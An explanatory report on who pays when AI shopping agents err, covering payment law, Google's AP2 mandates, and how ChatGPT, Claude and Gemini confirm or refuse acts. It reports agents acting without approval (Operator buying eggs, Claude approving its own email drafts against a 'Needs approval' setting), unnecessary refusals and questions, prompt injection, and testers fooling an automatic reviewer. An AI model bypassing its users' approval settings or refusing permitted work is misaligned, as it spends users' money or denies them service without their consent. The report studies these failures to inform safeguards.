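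Regulation Z's commentary on fraud is slightly broader than the debit commentary. It covers a transaction by someone who obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The quoted words, which the debit commentary lacks, could help a cardholder whose agent bought something because of instructions hidden in a web page.

A cardholder can also dispute a billing error without claiming that the charge was unauthorized. Billing errors include charges for the wrong amount and charges for goods that the cardholder didn't accept or the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

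This route works if the agent ordered a black chair and the shop sent a green one. If the agent ordered the green chair by mistake, the shop delivered what it had agreed to. The user might refuse the delivery and say they never accepted it, but their case is much weaker if they have unpacked the chair and used it for a week. Goodwin expects some users who merely dislike an agent's choice to report it as a delivery problem.

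Cardholders can also use some of their claims against a shop as a defence against the card issuer, after trying to settle with the shop. But the rule creates no new claims, so if the user has no right to cancel the order under contract law, the issuer doesn't have to refund it.

### How a chargeback moves the loss

When a bank refunds a card payment, the shop often bears the cost. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank through the card network, and the shop's bank takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence such as an order record or proof of delivery. Visa processed more than 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026).

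The Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks go further than US law requires by promising cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions and offering extra chargeback rights, which they fund through fees on shops. But if a bank decides that the user authorised the agent, neither zero liability nor the legal limits may protect the user.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects users who don't like the flight or handbag their agent bought to turn to returns and chargebacks (*The Next AI Frontier*, 2025). A shop can therefore lose money on a sale in which it did nothing wrong. If it has too many chargebacks, its payment processor may penalise it or stop serving it. Large shops can negotiate contracts that pass the cost to the company running the agent, but small shops usually can't.

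American Express has promised to cover some of these mistakes itself (Fortune, April 2026). For a purchase to be covered, American Express' *The next generation of commerce* requires the agent to be registered and to send the company details of what the cardholder approved. If the agent then buys something different, the cardholder first tries to return it and can then claim the cost. Requests for the "best" or a "really nice" product may not qualify, because nobody can easily verify whether the agent followed them.

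In November, Kiplinger described American Express as the only card provider offering such protection, but American Express's terms describe it as a future benefit. Users may want to check that it has started before relying on it.

Agents could also move payments away from cards. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that an agent looking for the lowest price may choose a new payment system, such as one based on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value). The user might save a dollar but lose the right to dispute the purchase.

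### When a platform had to ask first

Bank rules don't determine what the company behind an agent owes its user. The closest US precedent concerns children who bought things in mobile games on a parent's account.

After a parent entered a password to approve a purchase on an Apple device, a child could keep buying virtual goods for 15 minutes, and Apple did not make this clear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called this an unfair practice, and in January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to get customers' express, informed consent before charging them. Customers could consent to future charges in advance, but had to be able to withdraw that consent at any time.

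Amazon launched in-app purchases in November 2011 without requiring a password. In March 2012 it began to require one for single charges above $20, but children could still make any number of smaller ones. The FTC sued, and in April 2016 a federal judge found Amazon liable. Amazon and the FTC dropped their appeals a year later, which made more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds.

The FTC had to show that the practice caused substantial harm, that customers couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh it. It didn't matter that the parents had handed over their tablets, though that might well have defeated a claim against a bank. Apple and Amazon had designed the purchase process and took a share of the sales, so they could more easily add a password requirement than parents could guess that one was needed.

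Much of this also applies when a developer lets an AI agent spend without clearly asking the user for permission. A developer that takes a cut of each purchase, as Meta plans to with Muse, resembles Apple even more closely. But parents often didn't know that a game could charge them, while someone who connects a card to a shopping agent presumably expects it to buy things. The cases therefore give more support for requiring clear consent to an agent's spending powers than for requiring confirmation of every purchase.

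### Consent and authentication in the EU and UK

EU law comes closer to requiring a confirmation for each payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may lose up to €50, or more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK kept similar rules after Brexit, with a £35 limit.

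The directive also introduced strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval applies to a specific amount and payee. If an agent tries to use approval for a €250 monitor to pay €400, the payment should fail.

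This works well if the user is there to look at the phone, but Worldpay, a payment company, points out that the rule can stop an agent from finishing a purchase while the user is asleep. The rule exempts some low-risk payments, some payments of up to €30, and payments to shops that the user has put on a list of trusted payees with the bank. The last exemption is convenient for agents but risky, because it can let an expensive order through as easily as a cheap one.

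A shop can also collect a payment later under a mandate that the user authenticated in advance. If the mandate didn't state the exact amount and the shop takes more than the user could reasonably have expected, the user has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund. This refund right could help when an agent overspends, whereas US debit rules don't. It wouldn't help if the agent bought a monitor at the right price but in the wrong size.

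Reform has been slow. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on new payment rules in November 2025. In March 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said it was considering whether agent payments required regulatory changes, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), updated in November, states that no EU, UK or US law in force was written for purchases by AI agents.

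### How Google's protocol proves authority

GLEIF (2026) argues that existing law can determine who bears a loss, but that a practical way to prove what authority the user gave is still lacking. GLEIF runs an identification system for companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but several payment companies have started to build systems for proving authority.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It is a public set of rules for how agents, shops and payment companies exchange proof of a user's approval. The proof consists of two records called mandates, which are digitally signed so that any later change can be detected. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the user is buying. The payment mandate goes to the payment companies and covers the amount, the payee and the card.

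If the user is present, a purchase works roughly as follows, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of the order.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates.
3. A "trusted surface", which is ordinary software with no language model in it, shows them to the user. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both.
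4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the card details. It checks the mandate, with the card network if necessary, and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the current basket and asks for payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

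Each mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the order. If anyone alters the order, its hash changes, so an agent can't use approval for a pair of trainers to buy a television.

In one version of AP2, the signature comes from the company behind the agent rather than from the user's own key. The company signs after its software has obtained the user's consent. This is easier to set up, but it makes the evidence less convincing in a dispute between the user and that company.

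### Buying while the user is away

A user who won't be present for the purchase signs "open" mandates that set limits instead of approving a finished order. In one of AP2's examples, the agent may buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from a named shop for up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The mandates name the agent's signing key, so another agent can't use them.

When the agent finds the trainers for $199, it signs "closed" mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones. The shop must check the product, quantity and seller against the user's limits. The credential provider, and the card network if involved, must check the amount and payee. They must do this with ordinary code, not a language model, and must treat any limit they don't recognise as a failed check. The shop can also bring the user back to confirm the order.

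AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. A malicious page might lead the agent to choose a worse pair of shoes from the approved list, but it shouldn't be able to make the agent spend $900. AP2 also forbids the agent from signing a second order under the same mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first failed. That should prevent duplicates when a confirmation goes missing, although AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping orders without requiring them to.

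These checks depend on limits that software can evaluate. AP2's designers give the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for under $1,000, close to the main stage. Software can easily check the price, but AP2 has no standard field for "close to the main stage". The agent would have to list acceptable tickets, or the shop would have to ask the user.

The agent also drafts the limits that the user signs. If the user says $40 and the agent writes $400, a user who doesn't read the screen carefully will sign the wrong limit, and every later check will enforce it.

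### Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognise legitimate agents, and its Intelligent Commerce programme provides payment tokens and spending controls. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Visa says that purchases made without a person present need new "liability frameworks".

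Mastercard's Agent Pay issues tokens that tie an agent to a particular user. In *Inside agentic commerce* (2026), Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale imagine an agent that is asked for blue pants and buys underwear, because "pants" means underwear in Britain. They ask whether the shop, the agent's developer or the user should pay, but don't answer.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles checkout at participating shops. Stripe can issue a token that works at only one shop and only up to a set amount. ContentBase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* describes AP2 as a way to prove authority, which leaves the order itself to systems like the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The two could work together.

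None of these schemes by itself changes who pays under consumer law. But they may change the result of a dispute, because a card network can write its own chargeback rules and decide what counts as proof.

Mastercard is also preparing for agents that buy services from other agents. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes Mastercard's chief product officer on payments with "very high volumes, very small values". Nobody could confirm thousands of payments of a fraction of a cent each, so limits agreed in advance are probably the only practical safeguard for them. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously, so consumers may need more persuading.

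### Do better records stop a bad purchase?

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's show a charge, and the developer's show the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

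Luitel thinks AP2 supplies some of the missing evidence, but objects that it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep their records or how anyone would retrieve them. Fortune goes further in its headline, calling the system "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

The headline is too strong. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop to check a mandate before it completes an order, and the credential provider to check one before it releases a payment token. The agent in Luitel's example would have no mandate to buy a shirt, so a shop that followed AP2 would refuse the order. Luitel also wants a check at checkout, so Luitel and AP2 disagree less than it first appears.

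Luitel's objections about disputes still hold, because AP2 leaves dispute handling and record storage to others. AP2's signed limits also prevent purchases outside those limits only if the agent can't pay in some other way. Luitel's agent already has access to the user's shop account, so if the shop accepts an ordinary order from that account, the agent can bypass AP2, and the shop may not know that an agent placed the order.

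Senator Mark Warner introduced a partial remedy, the AI AGENT Act, in July 2026. The bill would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's permission. Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's request to the final purchase across every company involved.

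### One disputed $400 purchase

Suppose an American user asks an agent to buy a computer monitor for no more than $250, and the agent tries to order one for $400. The shop sends the right model in working order and doesn't accept returns.

| | Confirmation | Signed $250 limit | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the order go through? | Only if the user approves $400 | No, if the payment companies check the limit | Yes |
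| Best evidence | The screen the user approved | The signed mandate | The user's request, in the developer's records |
| Debit card | The user pays | If a check failed, the user has an argument but no clear right to a refund | The user probably pays |
| Credit card | The user pays | The user has a stronger argument than without a limit | The user probably pays, unless the issuer allows a dispute |

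If the agent asks for confirmation before buying, the user has a good chance of stopping the purchase. But if they tap "approve" without noticing the price, they have given the agent actual authority to spend $400, and the original limit will do little to help them in a dispute with the bank. If the screen showed $250 and the shop charged $400, the user could dispute the amount.

With a signed limit, the credential provider should refuse to issue a token for $400. If it issues one anyway, the mandate shows which company failed to do its job. The user could also argue that sending the bank the limit notified it that larger purchases weren't authorised. That argument is untested, and the regulations' commentary describes withdrawing a person's permission altogether, not setting a limit. American Express's planned protection would fit this case well if the agent were registered and had sent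 American Express the limit.

A signed limit can also work against the user. If the user had signed a $500 limit for any monitor from that shop, the $400 order would pass every check, and the shop could use the mandate to help prove that the user had authorised the purchase.

With neither safeguard, the user has to rely on the developer's records and the goodwill of the shop or card issuer. The user could bring a claim against the developer for exceeding the instructions it was given, and Goodwin says complying with the card networks' rules wouldn't prevent such a claim. But few people would sue over $400, and the developer's terms may limit what they can recover. In the EU, the right of withdrawal would usually give the user an easier remedy.

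### Who gains from each confirmation

Asking the user to confirm a purchase gives them a chance to stop it, and their confirmation gives other companies evidence that they agreed to it.

| Confirmation | What the user gains | Who else gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent shows the order and asks | A chance to catch a wrong item or price | The developer, which can show that the agent had permission |
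| The bank asks for a fingerprint or code | Protection against thieves, and against a changed amount or payee | The shop, since card-network rules often move fraud losses to the issuer after such a check |
| The user signs a limit in advance | A cap on losses while they are away | The shop and the payment companies, if the order is within the limit |
| The shop brings the user back before it accepts an order | A chance to clarify a vague request | The shop, through fewer returns and chargebacks |

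The company that designs the approval screen may therefore benefit even if the user hardly reads it. A developer could satisfy its lawyers with a button that says "Approve purchase" and leave the delivery fee and the no-returns rule on another page. A user who clicked the button would be unlikely to spot a bad deal and would find it much harder to dispute the charge later.

The FTC's order against Apple suggests a better standard, because it required consent to be informed. For the monitor purchase, that would mean showing the $400 total, the shop's name and its no-returns policy next to the button. Showing the user's original $250 limit beside the price would also help, and the agent already has both numbers.

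## Which acts do agent products confirm, hand back or refuse?

An approval screen that shows the total and the returns policy can help only if the agent stops to show it. Companies set different rules for when their agents stop. As of the second half of 2026, OpenAI's browser agent asks the user in the chat before it makes a payment, Google's leaves the last click to the user, and Anthropic's won't buy anything.

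These products treat an act in one of four ways:

- They do it without asking. Searching for flights usually falls here.
- They confirm it, and go ahead only once the user approves.
- They hand it back. The user takes control, types the card number or presses the button, and the agent continues from there.
- They refuse it, even if the user asks directly.

Confirming and handing back can differ by a single click, but the difference affects what the user can check. A user who confirms an order usually relies on the agent's description of it, which can be wrong, as Operator's total for the eggs was. Taking over lets the user see the shop's own checkout page, but it requires opening the agent's browser and finding the right place on the page, while approving takes one tap.

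### How Operator sorted its tasks

OpenAI published an unusually detailed set of rules when it launched Operator in January 2025. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) distinguishes a task, which is what the user wants, from the actions that lead to it. For example, buying shoes is a task, and searching for them, opening the checkout and paying are actions. OpenAI ranked tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others, and by how easy they would be to reverse.

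Operator was supposed to ask the user before making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In one of OpenAI's examples, it selects every email under a label and stops just before deleting them. Deleting those emails would affect only the user, so the rule covered more than consequential acts in the sense used here.

An early OpenAI test helps explain why. Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical requests, and it made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. The user could reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order, two bulk removals of email labels, and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. Only two of those five reached a third party, and the reminder could have done more harm than either. OpenAI estimated that safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk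 from such mistakes by about 90%.

Operator also required the user to watch it work on some websites. In an email account, for example, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI worried that Operator might accidentally share sensitive information there, which can happen between confirmations. But this "watch mode" could only check that the user was present, not that they were reading the page.

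Operator refused bank transactions, buying or selling shares, and other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI gives little reasoning beyond the size of the risk, though its example of a severe mistake is a large transfer to the wrong party. OpenAI also reports in the same document that Operator, which worked from screenshots, often misread long strings of characters such as Bitcoin wallet addresses. OpenAI doesn't make the connection, but this makes the caution look sensible, because a bank account number is a similar string and a user asked to approve a transfer might well miss one wrong digit.

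These refusals protected users from Operator's mistakes. Operator also refused to order certain chemicals, to protect other people from the user. Both kinds of refusal can be unnecessary. OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious, and on a standard test of chat requests, Operator avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

### From watching to walking away

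In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent still asked the user before making purchases or sending emails, and it refused account transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods. Once it entered an email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch and restricted what it could send from its command line, so that a malicious page would have less data to steal and fewer ways to send it out.

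ChatGPT agent paused at login pages and asked the user to take over the browser and enter the password, and it took no screenshots while the user typed, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* from September 2026. By then OpenAI had withdrawn the product and was sending users to ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks, which has its own "cloud browser" on a remote computer.

The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to public websites that didn't need a login or a payment. Notebookcheck reported that in August the cloud browser began to work on sites with a login. By late November OpenAI was describing bookings and payments too. It said the agent should ask in the chat before any act that could be hard to reverse or could create "a financial, legal, account, or other real-world commitment".

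Users now sign in through a secure form that sends the password straight to the remote browser, so the password never reaches the model. A second model first checks the page for signs of phishing. The session then stays signed in, so the agent can get back into the account for later tasks without asking for the password again.

A larger change is that the user no longer has to be present. Watch mode stopped Operator when the user looked away, but the cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer and pauses only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. The confirmation message may be the first thing the user sees of an hour's work, so it has to include everything the user needs to decide.

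OpenAI has also moved share trading from refusal to confirmation, at least for trades made through plugins. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, as of late November 2026, describes plugins that let adults with a US account trade assets inside ChatGPT. The financial company runs the confirmation screen and carries out the trade. The user must approve each trade separately, even if they have saved a permission. Because the company shows the order itself, the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to read a broker's web page correctly, as they would have with Operator.

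For other connected apps, such as email, users can choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk acts, and allow all acts. OpenAI gives emails, purchases and changes to files as examples of acts that may need more review. Users can't choose "allow all" for the whole account, but they may be able to choose it for a single app. For a mailbox, this gives ChatGPT standing authority with no limit on recipients, subject or time, although OpenAI's safety checks can still block an act.

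### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic is the strictest of the three companies about purchases. As of 12 November 2026, its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the browser agent from buying things, creating accounts, trading investments and handling sensitive card data, whatever the user's settings. Claude can presumably still fill a basket for the user to pay for, so the result may be close to handing the purchase back.

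For most other acts, the user picks one of three modes, which Claude's desktop app also offers. In "Manual", Claude asks before each act. In "Auto", Claude reviews each act for safety, blocks any it considers unsafe and asks when necessary. In "Skip", Claude acts without asking or checking. Auto is the default in the side panel that runs on Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent.

A few acts need explicit permission in every mode, including changing permission settings, entering sensitive information on websites, and permanently deleting files or messages. Sending an email and posting in public are not among them. In Auto mode, the agent may therefore ask the user before emptying the trash but not before sending a message to a client. Under the earlier distinction between changes to the user's own files and acts that reach third parties, the message needs confirmation more than the deletion does.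 Anthropic seems aware of the gap, since it advises users to consider Manual mode for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

Anthropic has also stopped prohibiting permanent deletion, which its guide still banned in the 30 August version. Deletion is now easier to authorise than a $3 purchase. Fraud may be part of the reason, since a hijacked agent that can pay is worth more to a criminal than one that can only delete. Ease of reversal can't explain the difference, because a shop will often refund $3 and nobody can restore an emptied trash folder.

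Google hands back more than OpenAI does. As of July 2026, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists final payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account as steps the agent may ask the user to complete. The agent is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a web form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. When the feature launched in January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the user must press the buy button when shopping and the post button on social media. Google's agent for Android apps works in much the same way. According to *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user must finish transactions and create accounts, but only has to confirm a message to a delivery driver.

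Letting the user decide whether to accept terms of service is sensible, because in the United States an agent's click on "I agree" would probably bind the user.

Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer and scheduled tasks, can do a little more on its own. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, in August 2026 Spark asked users to confirm purchases and handed back only the entry of details such as passwords and card numbers. Spark can also use the Chrome agent to browse, but Google doesn't explain which rule then applies to a purchase. Google warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may not be able to stop a mistake.

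Google's shopping assistant has a simpler task because it sells through selected shops. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, as of March 2026, the user selects "Buy" beside a product, reviews the order with the address and card already filled in, and presses "Pay with GPay", after which Gemini makes the purchase. This could count as confirming or as handing back, since the user presses the button that starts the payment but never visits the shop's page.

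The table shows the published rules for five acts. The Gemini in Chrome entry on posts is from January 2026, and the ChatGPT rule on files, from OpenAI's *Permission modes*, has no date.

| Act | ChatGPT (September to November 2026) | Claude in Chrome (November 2026) | Gemini in Chrome (July 2026) | Gemini Spark (August 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | Asks first | Refuses | Hands back | Asks first; hands back card details |
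| Email | Depends on the app's permission setting | Asks in Manual; reviews automatically in Auto | Asks first | Asks first |
| Public post | No specific rule; probably asks, since a post is hard to reverse | Same as email | Hands back | No specific rule; probably asks, as for other communications |
| Account creation | Probably asks first, as an account commitment | Refuses | Hands back | Asks before submitting the form; hands back the password |
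| File edit | Edits without asking inside the desktop app's workspace | Depends on the mode; always asks before permanent deletion; refuses to change system files | Asks before changing the user's data | Asks before editing shared documents |

These are the companies' own descriptions of what the agents should do. Google is especially careful, saying that its agent "may" hand a step back and "aims" to ask. It also warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission or ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. Google holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

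### A test of five agents

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) of the University of Washington checked whether agents follow their permission settings. They examined Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's coding agent Codex in late May and early June 2026. They opened a new account for each agent, looked through the menus and granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They then asked the agent to do something the settings allowed, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the request under each setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked that the agent had lost it.

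The clearest gap was between two modes of ChatGPT. Chat mode asked for approval before every act that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser that had no permission settings. It didn't ask before doing things that chat mode needed approval for, such as opening Gmail. A user who had set ChatGPT to ask first might therefore not be asked in agent mode.

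Michael and Roesner's example is about getting into a mailbox, which is less serious than sending something from it. OpenAI had separately trained the agent to ask before sending an email, and Michael and Roesner don't report that it failed to ask. OpenAI has since fixed part of the problem. The cloud browser now asks by default before it visits a new website, and it still asks about a payment later, even if the user has allowed the site.

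Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. In the browser's log, the request carried a label meaning no approval was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

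A draft harms nobody, and a user who asks for one would find it silly to have to approve its creation. But Michael and Roesner object that Claude was approving its own acts under a setting that was supposed to leave the decision to a human, and that users couldn't prevent this without disabling the tool. Their objection seems fair. If "Needs approval" means "needs approval unless Claude thinks you've already given it", the label should include that exception, because it would matter a great deal if Claude made the same inference about sending a message.

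Codex did better on this point. Its automatic review was off by default, and users could turn it on or off at any time, though only for all tools at once. In Cowork, an old session kept its access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, nearly all from academic papers. None combined precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement with little work for the user. Users of the commercial agents mostly had to choose between answering frequent questions and relying on an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. The companies did let users change permissions later, which only six of the 21 systems clearly allowed. The researchers had no access to the companies' code, and all five products may have changed since the study.

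### Where the rule runs

A rule such as "ask before buying" can run in the model, in the harness, or in a second model that reviews what the first one is about to do.

The model is best placed to work out what a click will do, but it judges each case separately and can wrongly conclude that it has permission, as OpenAI's research model did with the test wallet. Models also don't always refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of these tasks, while a version of Operator had refused 98%.

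Chrome's agent combines rules in the model with rules in the harness, according to 9to5Google. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, the harness checks the address against a fixed list and prompts the user. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which leaves the decision to the model. No web page can override the list, but the check misses banks that Google hasn't listed and doesn't cover individual clicks on a permitted site.

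Harness rules suit coding agents better. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces, with network access off by default. Codex can edit files in its workspace without asking but needs approval to go outside it. An agent that can't reach the network can't email anyone or buy anything, so the sandbox mostly limits its actions to the user's own files and keeps them from affecting other people.

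Users can weaken this protection by making exceptions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". The harness will apply that rule as written, which removes most of the protection because a Python program can do almost anything.

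In OpenAI's automatic review for Codex, a separate model decides whether the agent may leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues separated the roles partly because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer has only one job, and OpenAI can test and improve it separately.

In OpenAI's illustration of its own use, 720 of 10,000 acts needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

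OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that denies acts such as sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive acts that risk irreversible damage. The reviewer also considers what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk act if the user has given enough authority. An ambiguous instruction can therefore mislead both the reviewer and the agent.

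The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by transferring data or doing something irreversible that the user hadn't intended. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the extra misses weren't serious. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

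It also never reviews the acts inside the sandbox, which made up 9,280 of the 10,000. For a coding agent, most of those are edits the user can undo. A browser agent has no comparable sandbox, because every click goes to someone else's website. Its reviewer has to check each act or rely on something else to pick out the risky ones. Claude's Auto mode checks each act, and Anthropic warned in August that the mode used more of the user's allowance than the others.

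Anthropic gives stolen data and prompt injection as examples of what that review looks for. An email that quotes the right client the wrong price involves neither, so it would probably be sent.

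## How are models trained to stop before such acts, and how often do they?

Automatic review matters less if the agent itself stops to ask before it quotes a client the wrong price. Developers try to train the model to do this. A written rule to ask isn't enough, as Geoffrey Fowler found when Operator bought eggs without asking him.

### Turning a rule into a habit

Suppose a developer wants its agent to ask before it completes a purchase. The training might go like this:

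1. The developer collects example tasks, such as reordering printer paper, with the pages the agent would see along the way. A label marks the step where the agent should pause. Here that is the page with the order button, not the search results or the basket.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples, which means training it further until it tends to reproduce the labelled behaviour, including the question it puts to the user.
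3. In reinforcement learning, the model tries new tasks on practice websites. A grader, which may be ordinary software or another model, scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The grader should penalise two errors. Over-acting means going ahead when the agent should have asked, and over-asking means asking when it could have gone ahead. Say the grader deducts 10 points for over-acting and 1 point for over-asking, and there is a probability *p* that a step needs approval. Going ahead then costs the agent 10*p* points on average and asking costs 1 − *p*, so asking is the better choice whenever

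10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11

With these penalties, the agent should learn to ask whenever the chance that confirmation is needed is above about 9%. Equal penalties would raise the threshold to 50%. With no penalty for asking unnecessarily, the agent could avoid all penalties by asking about every click.

OpenAI's accounts are less detailed. OpenAI trained Operator on data that included people's demonstrations of computer tasks, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and correct its errors. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it added safety data to teach "our decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals" (OpenAI, 2025), meaning when the model should ask the user and when it should refuse. OpenAI doesn't show any examples or explain how it scored the model. It reports that unnecessary refusals of agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%, but gives no figure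 for unnecessary questions.

### Rules supplied in the prompt

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It then began training models to follow a policy written in their instructions, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk acts, and a business that builds on the model can add its own.

An office-supplies firm might let its agent spend up to $50 without asking but require approval for every email to a customer. To train a model to follow a written policy like this, a developer presumably needs examples of the same purchase under different policies. Otherwise the model could learn to handle that purchase the same way regardless of the policy.

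A written policy is also much quicker to change. When testers found that dots needed to be more careful about sensitive disclosures and asking the user, OpenAI rewrote the policy and retested some of the scenarios. The changes fixed the problems in those scenarios, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

The disadvantage is that a business can loosen its part of the policy. OpenAI advertises custom policies to developers as a way to suit "different levels of risk tolerance", but the money at risk may belong to the developer's customers. When GPT-5.4 came out, users couldn't yet set a stricter policy of their own.

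### What recall leaves out

OpenAI measures whether an agent stops for approval mainly by recall, the share of necessary confirmations that the agent asks for. If an agent takes 100 steps and 20 need approval, recall is the share of those 20 for which it asks.

| Agent | Asks when it should (of 20) | Asks when it needn't (of 80) | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 19 | 4 | 95% | 83% |
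| B | 20 | 80 | 100% | 20% |

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were necessary. Agent B asks about everything, so it has perfect recall, but nobody would want to use it. OpenAI reported both recall (99%) and precision (90%) for Operator's prompt-injection monitor, but only recall for Operator's confirmations.

OpenAI does look for over-asking elsewhere. The GPT-5.4 card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI tracks in ChatGPT traffic. This tracking is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure precision on the confirmation test.

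### The confirmation scores

OpenAI's first test, for Operator, had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator's average recall was 92%, meaning it failed to ask for roughly one in 12 of the confirmations it should have, so a case like Fowler's eggs isn't very surprising. The table shows the scores OpenAI has published since then, including those in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The "general" column gives the overall score for 2025 and the score OpenAI calls "general confirmation" for 2026.

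| Model | Date | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | No figure | No figure |
| o3 Operator | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | No figure |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |
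| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 93% | 100% | 99% |

ChatGPT agent also asked every time before it changed permissions, for example on a shared document.

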